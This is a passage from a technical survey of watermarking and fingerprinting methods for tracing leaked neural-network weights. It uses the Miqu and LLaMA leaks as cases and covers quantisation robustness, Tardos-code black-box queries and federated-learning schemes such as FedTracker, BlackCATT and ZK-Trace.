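Mistral had an easier problem than Meta had faced with LLaMA, because it had given its model to a few selected customers, while Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied through a public form. Still, Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" leaves the number of copies unclear. Mistral also had a business relationship with the source, which may have let it respond privately in ways Meta could not. Mensch described the source within days, without giving a name, whereas Meta never publicly said who had leaked LLaMA. Neither company contained its leak, though Meta sent takedown requests,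 while Mistral seems to have let the original upload stay online.

### What "watermarked" leaves open

It is tempting to read Mensch's statement as a success for traitor tracing: Mistral marked the copy, the copy leaked, and Mistral named the source. Liu and colleagues cite the Miqu and LLaMA leaks in their paper on PPMoE as reasons to mark each licensee's copy. But Mensch's few words leave several questions unanswered:

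- **Was the mark in the weights or in the outputs?** "Watermark" can mean a pattern in the weights, or a statistical pattern in the text that a model writes. The second kind does not have to depend on software that a leaker can simply leave out. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a text watermark for models whose weights are public, and reports that it remains easy to detect after quantisation to eight or four bits. The fact that Miqu was quantised therefore doesn't settle which kind it carried.
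- **Was the mark specific to one customer?** If all the early-access copies had the same mark, it was only an ownership watermark.
- **Did the mark identify the source?** Mistral may have read the customer's identity from the leaked file, or it may have learned it another way.
- **Who quantised the model, and when?** Mensch did not say whether Mistral had sent out a quantised copy or the employee had made one. If Mistral quantised it, he also did not say whether the company added the mark before or after.

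Mistral has not published a description of the watermark, and nobody outside the company appears to have found it. So although the Miqu leak is documented and Mistral called the leaked copy watermarked, there is no documented use of a fingerprint to trace the leak.

### How a fingerprint can survive rounding

When the model appeared, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised it to remove the watermark. Whether that would work depends on how the developer made the watermark.

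Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common eight-bit method. The software finds the largest weight in a row, C, multiplies every weight in that row by 127/C and rounds the results to whole numbers, which it stores. To run the model, it multiplies the whole numbers by C/127. If C is 1.27, the grid for that row has steps of 0.01.

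Suppose a developer marks a copy by adding 0.001 to some weights and subtracting 0.001 from others, according to a secret pattern for each recipient. Here are four of the weights:

| Original weight | Mark | Marked weight | Original after rounding | Marked copy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2312 | +0.001 | 0.2322 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2345 | +0.001 | 0.2355 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.4127 | −0.001 | 0.4117 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
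| 0.4156 | −0.001 | 0.4146 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Rounding has erased the mark in the first weight, because 0.2312 and 0.2322 both become 0.23. A fingerprint that depended on this weight alone would be gone. Rounding would probably also erase a fingerprint that changed a single bit in each copy, although that would have been enough to trace the unaltered LLaMA files.

The second weight was just below 0.235, where rounding switches from 0.23 to 0.24. The mark raised it above that point, so the marked and original weights differ by 0.01 after rounding, ten times the size of the mark.

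If the weights are spread evenly between the grid points, a mark that shifts each weight by one-tenth of a step pushes about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary. That weight ends up a full step from where it would have rounded without the mark, which is ten times the original shift. The other nine lose the mark, so on average rounding leaves it as strong as before.

Now suppose the developer marked 10,000 weights. After the leak, the developer rounds the original model in the same way, subtracts it from the leaked copy and correlates the difference with each recipient's pattern. About 1,000 weights differ, each by 0.01 in the direction of the leaker's pattern, so the leaker's score is about

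1,000 × 0.01 = 10

This is the same as the score before rounding, 10,000 × 0.001. An innocent recipient's pattern agrees with about half of the 1,000 differences and disagrees with the rest, so their score is around 0, give or take √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3. The developer can easily tell this score from the leaker's.

Four-bit rounding makes this harder. If the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, the grid step grows to about 0.18, and the mark pushes only about 55 of the 10,000 weights across a boundary. The leaker's expected score is still 10, but innocent recipients' scores now vary by about 1.3. Marking a million weights would widen the gap again, raising the leaker's expected score to 1,000 and the spread of innocent recipients' scores to about 13.

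This works because the pattern does not depend on where the rounding boundaries are. Li and colleagues instead built a watermark that disappears when someone quantises the model. During training they kept each weight within 0.4 of a grid step of its rounded value, so that none could cross a boundary. The seven-billion-weight LLaMA model produced their watermark message in 81% of tests at full precision and behaved normally once rounded to eight bits. Rounding erases even a mark spread over many weights if none of the changes alters a weight's rounded value.

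### Measurements on quantised language models

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tested recipient fingerprints on the same LLaMA model. Its method rearranges or rescales parts of the network instead of adding small numbers to the weights. These changes hardly affect the model's answers, and a secret choice at each layer encodes one or two bytes of the recipient's identity. Most of the fingerprints were 64 bytes long.

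Fernandez and colleagues then rounded the weights to three bits, which allows only eight values. A fast reading of a small sample of the weights recovered 70% to 100% of the bytes, depending on the kind of rearrangement. The full reading took about 20 minutes and recovered at least 99.4%. Even half of the 64 bytes would identify a copy reliably, because an unrelated model would match that many by chance less than once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Quantisation therefore did not prevent identification. However, they warn that a recipient who knows the method can rearrange the network again and erase the fingerprint. The developer could still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy but could not tell which recipient's copy it was.

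PPMoE is closer to the worked example, because it adds small changes to many weights. Liu and colleagues rounded the marked weights to eight, four, three and two bits with three methods. They recovered every fingerprint from the weights down to two bits with two of the methods, and down to three bits with the third, which rotates the weights before rounding them. The models were unusable at two bits, so a leaker who relied on rounding alone would have ruined the model before removing the fingerprint, at least with the first two methods.

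A developer who sends out quantised copies can also add the mark after rounding, by changing some of the stored whole numbers. *EmMark* (2024) does this for ownership watermarks in models with up to 70 billion weights, the size of Miqu. It puts 300 bits in each eight-bit layer or 40 bits in each four-bit layer, and recovered all of them in its tests. The same approach could in principle hold a different codeword for each customer. But a recipient might convert the copy to a coarser format, as many of Miqu's users did, and the mark would have to survive that second rounding.

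Those are all white-box readings. Liu and colleagues still recovered at least 84.4% of the codeword's symbols when they read PPMoE's fingerprint from the answers of models rounded to four bits.

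## Identifying a recipient by querying a suspect model

Meta and Mistral could both download their leaked models and examine the files. If a leaker instead keeps the files private and sells a service built on them, the developer can open an account, send inputs and look at the answers, but may never see the weights.

If a suspect model can only be queried, the fingerprint has to be in its answers to triggers, such as an image of random noise that the copy has learned to label as a 7. A good scheme needs few queries, because each one may cost money and a long run of strange images may alert the operator.

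### Separate triggers or shared ones

The obvious design gives every recipient their own triggers. Li, Wang and Liew (2021) proposed this in *Merkle-Sign* for models that several organisations train together. A central server embeds a different secret key in each participant's copy, and a key can be a few triggers with random labels. If a model leaks, the server checks whose key it responds to.

However, the developer doesn't know whose triggers to try, and may have to try every recipient's. In a classifier with ten classes, an unrelated model matches a trigger's label about one time in ten, so it would match six in a row about one time in a million. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore count six queries per recipient, or 600 for a hundred recipients.

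A developer could lower that count to about 116 queries by dropping each recipient at the first wrong answer, since most innocent recipients would fail on their first trigger. But this shortcut would also drop the leaker if fine-tuning had damaged even one of the leaker's triggers.

Separate triggers don't withstand collusion either. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) tested them on jointly trained models, where averaging copies damaged separate triggers much as it damaged shared ones.

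In the 2023 scheme, every copy learns the same triggers, but each recipient's copy gives different answers to them, so one query provides evidence about all the recipients. With a hundred recipients and one leaker, the developer needed an average of 18 queries.

### Class labels as the symbols of a codeword

In this scheme, a recipient's codeword is the list of class labels that their copy gives to the triggers, with each label serving as one symbol. A digit classifier has ten classes, so the scheme needs a version of the Tardos code with ten symbols instead of two.

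Skoric and colleagues calculated that larger alphabets can shorten the code by 35% to 80% if colluders can use only symbols they received. Extra symbols are hard to add to a film, but a ten-class classifier already has ten possible answers that could serve as symbols.

To build the code, the developer draws a secret list of probabilities for each trigger, one for each label. The list comes from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives a list p₁, …, p_q a density proportional to

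p₁^(κ−1) × p₂^(κ−1) × … × p_q^(κ−1)

q is the number of labels, and κ controls how evenly the probability is spread among them. When κ is small, one or two labels usually have most of the probability. When κ is 100, every label in a ten-class problem has a probability close to 10%. The developer then uses this list of probabilities to draw a label independently for each recipient.

After each query, the developer updates every recipient's score, using the same formulas as the binary code. If p is the probability of the label that the suspect model gave, then

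- a recipient whose assigned label matches it gains √((1−p)/p) points;
- a recipient whose assigned label differs loses √(p/(1−p)) points.

At p = 0.1 a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.33, while at p = 0.5 each is worth 1 point. Here are the scores of two recipients after four queries:

| Suspect's answer | Its probability | Recipient A's label | A's points | Recipient B's label | B's points |
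|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | +3 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | +3 | 9 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **+6** | | **+1.33** |

Both recipients match two or more answers, but A matches the two rare ones and is the stronger suspect.

*Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2011) points out that these are the only scores that give an innocent recipient an average of 0 and a variance of 1 at every value of p. For p = 0.1, the variance is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × 0.33² = 1. After 100 queries, an innocent recipient's score therefore has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, whatever answers the suspect model gave. This assumes that the answers are independent of the labels the innocent recipient received.

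The developer also needs a threshold that allows for the number of queries so far. The 2023 paper takes one from Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*. The chance that a given innocent recipient's score reaches Z after t queries is at most

exp(−(Z²/2t) × 1/(1 + Z/(3t√τ)))

where τ is the smallest probability that the developer allows any label to have. With τ = 0.038 and a one-in-a-million limit, the threshold is about 56 points after 18 queries, 81 after 100 and 192 after 1,000. If every label has a probability of 10%, a lone leaker whose copy answers every trigger as taught gains 3 points a query and crosses the threshold on the 19th.

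### Stopping before the triggers run out

A developer who has 1,000 triggers shouldn't send them all, because the operator of the suspect service can record them, and they may then be useless the next time. Li and colleagues describe a "spoil attack", in which a thief who learns the triggers retrains the stolen model to give random answers to them. The operator could also ignore inputs it recognises or pass them to a different model.

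Triggers that the developer has never sent may also stop working. Li and colleagues warn that many schemes use triggers of one kind, such as white noise, so training a model to forget a few can damage the rest. That is a concern for the 2023 scheme, which mainly used noise images. When recipients share triggers, exposing one also makes it useless for identifying any of them.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González limit the exposure with a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald invented in the 1940s. The developer keeps a running ratio for each recipient: the probability of the observed scores if that recipient is a colluder, divided by their probability if the recipient is innocent. Each answer multiplies the ratio by a new factor. After every query there are three possibilities:

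- If any recipient's ratio exceeds about a million, the developer accuses that recipient.
- If every recipient's ratio is below about one in a thousand, the developer clears the suspect model.
- Otherwise, the developer sends another trigger.

These limits come from the target error rates: a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent recipient and a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a colluder.

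In an idealised case, ten labels are equally likely and a model merged from six colluders' copies always gives the most common label among those copies. Each colluder's label then matches about 34% of the merged model's answers, compared with 10% for an innocent recipient. A match multiplies a recipient's ratio by 0.34/0.10 = 3.4, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.66/0.90 = 0.73. A typical colluder's ratio passes a million after roughly 70 queries, while a typical innocent recipient's falls below one in a thousand after about 45.

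In *Optimal sequential fingerprinting*, Laarhoven (2015) applied Wald's test to fingerprinting codes and argued that it was generally preferable to a sequential version of the Tardos code. Wald's test suits black-box tracing particularly well because the developer decides when to send the next query, whereas someone tracing a pirated film must wait for the pirate to release the next segment.

The test requires knowing how colluders' scores behave, but a merged neural network is too complicated for the usual theory to predict this. The developer therefore merges random groups of its own copies and measures the scores. These measurements become unreliable if the real colluders also fine-tune or prune their merged model. To catch colluders that the ratio test misses, the developer in the 2023 scheme also accuses any recipient whose total score passes the threshold given by the formula in the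 previous section.

### What the MNIST experiment found

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained the 100 small MNIST classifiers described earlier on up to 1,000 triggers, and designed the fingerprints for at most six colluders. They trained each copy on the digits and ran through the full set of triggers after every 100 ordinary batches. The black-box fingerprint reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.52%, and adding the white-box fingerprint reduced it to 97.46%.

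They then averaged random groups of copies and queried the merged models. In some tests they also fine-tuned the merged model for ten passes through a separate set of images, or set 80% of the weights in its filters to zero. The scheme identified at least one colluder every time, including in tests on 2,500 random groups of six.

Zero misses in 2,500 independent tests would be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in 800, and these tests were not fully independent because every group came from the same 100 copies. The paper gives no measured rate of false accusations.

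Clearing an unrelated model took far more queries than catching a lone leaker, because the developer has to wait until the ratios of all 100 recipients have fallen below the lower limit. It took an average of 301 queries with κ = 0.1 and 226 with κ = 100. If operators spoil every trigger they see, 1,000 triggers are enough to catch about 55 lone leakers but to clear only three or four innocent models. A developer should therefore have some other reason to suspect a service before querying it.

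The higher κ also reduced the number of queries needed to catch colluders. This suggests that averaging networks acts rather like a majority vote on each trigger, the kind of attack that a high κ handles best. But in later tests on larger networks, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that κ = 100 sometimes led them to accuse particular innocent recipients, especially after colluders had heavily pruned and retrained the merged model. Pruning removed most of the fingerprint, and retraining restored the network's natural bias toward certain labels, so its answers could match an innocent recipient's labels. The researchers used κ = 0.5 instead.

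### Answers that no colluder's copy gave

The Tardos code relies on the marking assumption, which here means that the label a merged model outputs for a trigger must match the label from at least one colluder's copy. This assumption sometimes fails for neural networks, and the table shows how often it failed in the 2023 experiment.

| Leaked model | Not changed further | Then fine-tuned | Then pruned |
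|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Average of two copies | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Average of six copies | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

One cause is that a classifier scores every label and answers with the highest. Imagine that the trigger is an ordinary picture of a 3, which one copy has learned to call a 7 and another has learned to call a 9. If the copies differ only in their last layer, averaging their weights also averages their scores:

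| | Score for 3 | Score for 7 | Score for 9 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 4 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Second copy | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Each copy's prearranged label loses half its strength, while the correct label, which was second in both, keeps its full strength and ranks first. Ordinary pictures therefore make poor triggers, and in the experiment they required more queries. Noise images avoid this problem because they have no correct label, but an operator can spot them easily. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that blending 90% of an ordinary picture with 10% noise was a reasonable compromise.

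Merged networks also give unexpected answers because averaging the weights of several layers does not average the outputs. For example, the two-unit network from the discussion of film copies has input weights 3 and 5 and output weights 2 and 7, and it gives 41 for an input of 1. Swapping the two units leaves that answer unchanged. Averaging the original and swapped versions produces input weights of 4 and 4 and output weights of 4.5 and 4.5, which changes the answer to 4 × 4.5 + 4 × 4.5 = 36.

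Copies that start training from different random weights are likely to have their units arranged differently. In the 2023 experiment, tracing failed with such copies, probably because they had memorised the triggers through features too different to combine. The developer therefore has to start every copy from the same weights.

An answer that matches none of the colluders' labels lowers all of their scores. An innocent recipient's score still averages zero as long as the answer is unrelated to their label. Violating the marking assumption therefore mainly helps colluders escape, and the developer can compensate with more queries. If two colluders average their copies and every label has a probability of 10%, each gains about 1.5 points per query and typically crosses the score threshold after 44 queries. If 31.7% of the answers match neither colluder's label, the gain falls to about 0.92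 points per query and crossing the threshold takes about 85 queries.

Extra queries help only while most answers still resemble those of the colluders' copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that in deeper networks on harder image tasks, a merged model's answers to triggers often bear almost no relation to those of the original copies, which makes tracing virtually impossible. In *BlackCATT*, they address this by simulating mergers while training the copies. The method has been demonstrated only on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas language models answer in free text.

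## Tracing leaks among the participants in federated learning

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. For example, hospitals that can't send one another patient records could still train a shared model for reading scans. In each round, a central server called the aggregator sends the current model to the participants. They train it on their own data and return only the changed weights, which the aggregator averages to make the model for the next round. If a weight starts at 0.50 and three hospitals with equal amounts of data return 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54, the next round starts from 0.52. Every hospital therefore gets a working copy of the model and could leak or sell it.

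### Why joint training makes tracing harder

A developer who licenses a finished model marks each copy once, but an aggregator issues new copies every round, and a participant can keep any of them. A thief may settle for a copy from halfway through training, so the fingerprint has to work long before the model is finished. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suggest, as a cautious deadline, that tracing should work by the time the shared model becomes better than one a participant could train alone. In their experiment with handwritten digits, participants training alone reached an average accuracy of 85.91%.

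Averaging, which colluders use as an attack in other settings, is also a problem here because the aggregator does it every round. If 50 participants return copies with 50 different marks, each mark keeps only a fiftieth of its strength in the average, and every participant's next copy contains all 50 marks.

*ZK-Trace* measured this crowding with public 128-bit marks, which the participants trained into their own copies before the aggregator averaged them. With five participants and the CIFAR-10 photographs, practically every bit was still readable in the average. With 40 participants, 76% of the bits were right. With 120, only 63% were right, compared with 50% for guessing, though the marks could still be matched to the right participants in 61% of cases. The marks can show only who helped train the model, not who leaked it, because every participant received the same average.

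Collusion is easier too, since one party can join under two names and collect two copies.

### From one shared mark to one per participant

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes WAFFLE as the first watermarking scheme for federated learning. After each round of averaging, WAFFLE's aggregator retrains the model on a set of triggers. The triggers are the same for every participant, so the watermark can help prove ownership but can't identify who leaked a copy.

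The aggregator has none of the participants' data, so it has to retrain on artificial triggers alone, which can make the network forget its real task. The effect is worst in networks with batch normalisation, whose layers rescale signals according to their average and spread, because artificial images have very different averages from real ones. Shao and colleagues applied WAFFLE to such a network with 50 participants, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.04% to 25.66%. When *ZK-Trace* later tested WAFFLE on another network with batch normalisation, accuracy stayed at about 85%, but the mark was weak, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

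FedTracker keeps a shared watermark and adds a fingerprint for each participant. The aggregator does four things in every round:

1. It averages the participants' work as usual.
2. It trains the shared triggers into the average. To protect the real task, it keeps a running total of how the weights have moved during training, and removes any part of a trigger update that would push them back. If training has moved two weights in the direction (1, 0) and the triggers call for a change of (−0.3, 0.4), the aggregator applies only (0, 0.4).
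3. It makes a copy for each participant and writes a different 128-bit codeword into the scaling factors of the batch-normalisation layers. As in the method of Uchida and colleagues, the sign of a secret weighted sum gives each bit. Training continues until the sums are a safe distance from zero.
4. It sends out the copies.

To trace a leak, the aggregator reads the scaling factors and scores every participant. The participant with the highest score becomes the suspect. The score uses the size of each sum as well as its sign, which avoids most ties.

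Shao and colleagues tested FedTracker with 10 to 50 participants on four image classifiers. It matched every copy to the right participant and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 50 participants and the network that WAFFLE had ruined, accuracy was 88.63%, compared with 89.04% without marks. Tracing still worked after 30 passes of fine-tuning, rounding to eight bits and an attempt to overwrite the fingerprint with a new one. However, the tests didn't include collusion, and reading the fingerprint requires the weights.

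FedCIP (2023) has the participants mark the model themselves, so that the method can work with encryption that hides their individual updates from the aggregator. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out that each round's model contains the marks of everyone who took part in it, so the investigator needs leaked weights from several rounds to narrow the suspects down to one. A thief who takes a single good copy and never updates it would probably escape.

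Other schemes put the fingerprint in the model's answers. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), by Yu and colleagues, gives each participant's copy its own trigger behaviour. *ZK-Trace* re-tested this scheme and FedTracker with ten participants, and both schemes identified the source of every unaltered copy. On CIFAR-10, the copies were 82.5% accurate with Yu's scheme and 83.8% with FedTracker, compared with 84.7% for models with only a group ownership mark.

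*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TraMark, which deals with averaging by keeping some weights out of it. The aggregator divides the weights into a large region for the task and a small one for the fingerprint. It averages everyone's changes in the task region, but each copy keeps its own values in the fingerprint region. The aggregator then trains each copy on its participant's triggers, changing only the fingerprint region. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.54%.

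This separation also helps colluders. The task region is the same in every copy, so two participants who subtract one copy from the other will see differences only in the fingerprint region and know which weights to attack. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues call the design inherently vulnerable to collusion. They add that the aggregator picks the region only after the model has largely learned its task, which leaves earlier copies unprotected.

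*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies individual triggers to language models and to models that handle both text and images. It reports verification rates near 100%, with main-task performance typically within 1–2% of normal. The marks withstood fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, all of which a participant can do alone.

### What the training rounds do to a fingerprint

The fingerprints can interfere with one another even if the aggregator keeps a separate copy for each participant. Each participant trains a marked copy, so the changes it sends back contain traces of its mark, and the aggregator passes those traces on to the other participants.

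In their 2024 study, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested how much this matters. They used the small digit classifier and the two kinds of fingerprint from their earlier work, now with 100 participants. Ten participants trained in each of 1,640 rounds, and the aggregator applied their average change to all 100 copies before marking them again.

The white-box fingerprints were unaffected. Each participant's secret direction is at right angles to all the others, and strengthening one participant's mark also cancels interference from the other marks. The researchers could identify every member of 500 random groups of six, even after setting 80% of the merged model's neurons to zero.

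The black-box fingerprints were useless for tracing most leaks, even though they seemed just as intact, with the copies giving the right answers to practically all their triggers. The table shows how often the aggregator failed to identify anyone responsible in 500 tests.

| Leakers | Copies averaged only | Then fine-tuned | Then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (nothing to average) | 84.2% | 71.8% |
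| 2 | 99.4% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This probably happened because very few neurons had learned the triggers. Updates from other participants keep changing the neurons that matter for recognising digits, so the triggers end up in a small group of weak neurons that the task hardly uses. Those neurons respond to the triggers in an intact copy, but stop doing so when someone averages or retrains it.

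The remedy was dropout, which switches off a random 20% of a layer's inputs at each step of the trigger training. Because any neuron may be off at a given step, the training spreads the triggers over more of them. With dropout, the aggregator caught at least one leaker in every test. For groups of six who had also pruned the merged model, it needed an average of 97 of the 1,000 triggers.

Marking 100 copies in every round takes a lot of computing, so the researchers tried marking in every round at first, then in every tenth and finally in every hundredth. This cut the number of marking steps from 1,640 to about 725. The aggregator still missed nobody, but the average number of triggers for pruned groups of six rose to 140.

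In 2025 Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, tried to steer the triggers towards weights that the task needs, because attackers are less likely to change those. The aggregator can't test which weights matter, as it has no data, so they used two substitutes. One assumes that large weights matter most. Before each marking step, the aggregator multiplies every weight θ by

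exp(2|θ|) / exp(2|θ_max|)

where θ_max is the largest weight in the layer. If that is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 45% of its value while the largest stays as it is, so the triggers have to make use of the large weights. The other method assumes that important weights are nearly the same in all copies, and shrinks those that vary most.

Both methods reduced the number of queries in tests on 500 coalitions of up to ten colluders, except that the second did worse when the colluders fine-tuned the merged model. The methods improved a scheme that already worked on digits, but larger networks needed a more thorough change.

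### BlackCATT and simulated collusion

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues began with the test described at the start, in which averaging two of 20 participants' copies ruined the triggers but kept the model accurate. They used VGG16, a much larger classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging damaged the triggers more than any other attack they compared. Their scheme, BlackCATT, published in February 2026, prepares the copies for this attack during training.

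One measure of a fingerprint is its violation rate, the share of triggers on which a merged model breaks the marking assumption by giving a label that no colluder's copy was taught. If two colluders hold different labels and the merged model picks one of ten classes at random, the rate is 80%, and the model's answers don't help identify the colluders.

BlackCATT's aggregator starts each round by calculating how much each participant's weights changed, then adds the average change to every copy. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in one copy and 0.54 in another, and the two participants return 0.52 and 0.55. The average change is 0.015, so the new values are 0.515 and 0.555. The copies still differ by 0.04, which may be part of a fingerprint. Ordinary averaging would have set both weights to 0.535, and the aggregator would have had to teach the triggers again from scratch.

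Next, the aggregator trains each copy on the shared triggers and that participant's labels. It also picks five other participants at random, averages the copy with each of theirs and checks how the merged models answer. The loss for participant j is

L_j = CE(W_j, θ_j) + 0.1 × Σ min[CE(W_j, θ_jm), CE(W_m, θ_jm)]

Here W_j is the set of triggers with j's labels, θ_j is j's copy, and θ_jm is the average of j's copy and that of another participant, m. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives the right label a high probability. The sum runs over the five simulated partners.

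The minimum matters because the merged model can't give both participants' labels for the same trigger. Suppose j's label for a trigger is 7, m's is 9, and the merged model gives them probabilities of 15% and 5%, with 80% for a 3. The losses are −ln 0.15 = 1.9 for the 7 and −ln 0.05 = 3.0 for the 9. Training reduces the smaller loss, so it pushes the merged model towards 7. Either label is enough for tracing, and the merged model is already closer to giving 7.

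The aggregator also adjusts the triggers, which start as random noise. In each round it alters their pixels slightly to make the labels easier for all the copies to learn. Smaller differences between copies are then enough to produce different answers, so the fingerprints interfere less with the task.

Networks with batch normalisation need one more step, because their copies gradually drift apart until a change that improves one copy harms another. To prevent this, the aggregator uses functional regularisation. It runs every copy on a set of ordinary images and penalises it when its outputs differ from the average of all the copies' outputs. The images need no labels and can be unrelated to the task. A set of 500 pictures of paintings worked for a network learning to classify photographs.

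### How well BlackCATT catches colluders

The main tests used 250 triggers and 20 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The models were VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18, a network with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For 100 random coalitions, the table shows how often the aggregator failed to catch any member, depending on when the coalition stole its copies.

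| Network | Round of theft | Accuracy | Pairs missed, triggers from that round | Pairs missed, final triggers | Groups of five missed, triggers from that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 250 | 86.5% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 500 | 87.5% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18 | 250 | 68.9% | 8% | 72% | 82% |
| ResNet18 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
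| ResNet18 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the end of training, no colluding pair escaped tracing on either network. Ordinary trigger training identified lone leakers about as well as BlackCATT did, but failed against coalitions. BlackCATT also remained mostly effective when colluders combined their copies by taking whole layers from them at random, though it had been trained only against averaged copies.

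Tracing is weakest against participants who steal the model early in training. A pair who took their VGG16 copies at round 250 lost about one percentage point of accuracy and usually weren't caught. The aggregator should at least keep its old triggers, since the final ones are much worse at catching early thieves. It can also adjust the triggers more often. With five adjustments per round instead of one, the chance of catching a pair with ResNet18 reached 50% by round 125 instead of round 255, but the model's best accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.5%.

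Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues treat a 50% chance of detection as a sufficient deterrent, partly because colluders can't work out their own odds of being caught. That seems reasonable for a hospital that would lose its place in the group, but less convincing for someone who joined under a false name and has nothing to lose.

Further changes to the merged model help the colluders avoid detection. After they pruned the model and fine-tuned it with all their data, detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Heavier pruning let more of them escape but also made the model less accurate.

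False accusations are harder to assess. The limit on their probability was one in a million for each innocent participant, and none occurred, but a few thousand tests are too few to confirm a rate that low. The researchers therefore raised the limit to one in ten and counted the errors. In tests on real leaks with 20, 40 or 60 participants, they accused an innocent one at most 4.2% of the time. When they queried 250 unrelated models, they wrongly accused somebody in 8.4% of cases. Both rates are under 10%, but the theory behind the limit assumes that triggers are independent of their labels, and BlackCATT adjusts its triggers to suit the labels. With a much lower limit, false accusations could still be more common than the theory predicts.

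All of these tests gave the participants similar data. Real hospitals see different patients, and copies trained on very different data may be harder to keep compatible.

### ZK-Trace and certified accusations

*ZK-Trace* (September 2026), by contrast, leaves the recipient fingerprint out of the training rounds. It is meant for stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation and jointly train a classifier to recognise jamming and spoofing. A leaked copy could help an attacker find signals that the classifier misses. The experiments simulated ten stations by dividing up recordings from one measurement campaign, with CIFAR-10 as a second test.

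During training, the shared model contains only the public marks that show who contributed. Afterwards, the server makes a copy for each station and fine-tunes a secret binary Tardos codeword into it. Because the codeword is added after training, averaging between rounds can't damage it. But copies from the training rounds have no codeword, so a station that saved one from a late round could leak a nearly finished model without being traced.

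The server can write the codeword into the network's weights or its features. The weight version stores 512 bits in the batch-normalisation scaling factors and is designed to withstand two colluders. The feature version stores 2,048 bits in the network's internal responses to fixed test inputs and is designed to withstand three.

With ten stations and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone innocent, the threshold for the weight version is about 97 points. If the server read the codeword perfectly, a lone leaker would score about 326 on average. Colluders would split roughly that total, so two would average about 163 each, three 109 and five 65. In practice the server misreads some bits, which lowers these scores.

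The server identified the leaking station in every test with a single leaked copy and traced every sampled pair. At the threshold of 97 points, it traced 65% of groups of three on the navigation data and 50% on CIFAR-10, and no more than 10% of groups of five. With the feature version, it traced every sampled group of up to five on both datasets. It did not accuse an innocent station with either version.

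*ZK-Trace* also adds a check before an accusation. A program takes the bits recovered from the leaked copy and calculates an upper limit on the chance that any innocent station would score above the threshold. If the limit is low enough, the accusation is certified. Otherwise, the high score is only a lead to investigate. The calculation remains valid even if reading errors come in clusters, as they may in a neural network, but it assumes that an innocent station's codeword had no influence on the leaked bits. In a test of the weight version with this check, the server correctly traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 averaged pairs.

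The name refers to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Each station has a private credential and can use such a proof to confirm its identity in a dispute. The proof can't show who leaked the model, since a guilty station also has a valid credential.

The weight version of these fingerprints lowered the accuracy of the issued copies by about 4.5 percentage points, and the feature version lowered it by 4.8 points on the navigation data and 6.1 on CIFAR-10. The average share of each interference type that the classifier recognised fell by 10.9 points, with larger losses for the types that were already hard to recognise. An operator might reasonably decide that a detector with losses this large isn't worth protecting.

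One way leakers can escape tracing is distillation, in which they train a new model to imitate the leaked one. Distillation removed the weight fingerprint and produced a model with about 80% accuracy. The feature fingerprint survived in all 20 tests when the new model imitated the leaked model's internal responses, but in none when it imitated only the final answers.

A station that knows its own codeword can also attack both versions at once, by training the weight bits towards their opposites and scrambling the feature bits. After a moderate amount of training, five of 20 copies escaped tracing, and after twice as much, all 20 did. After four times as much, the training had reversed the weight bits so consistently that the server could recognise the tampering in every copy. The attacker therefore has to judge when to stop without seeing the score.

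### Trusting the aggregator

All the schemes in which the aggregator adds the fingerprints assume that the aggregator is honest. Shao and colleagues call the server "trusted and honest", and Xu and colleagues describe it as "always reliable". This is a reasonable assumption when a company licenses its own model, because the company has little reason to leak it. The assumption is less safe in federated learning, where the model belongs to the whole group and the aggregator may be a contractor or a member with as much to gain from selling the model as anyone else.

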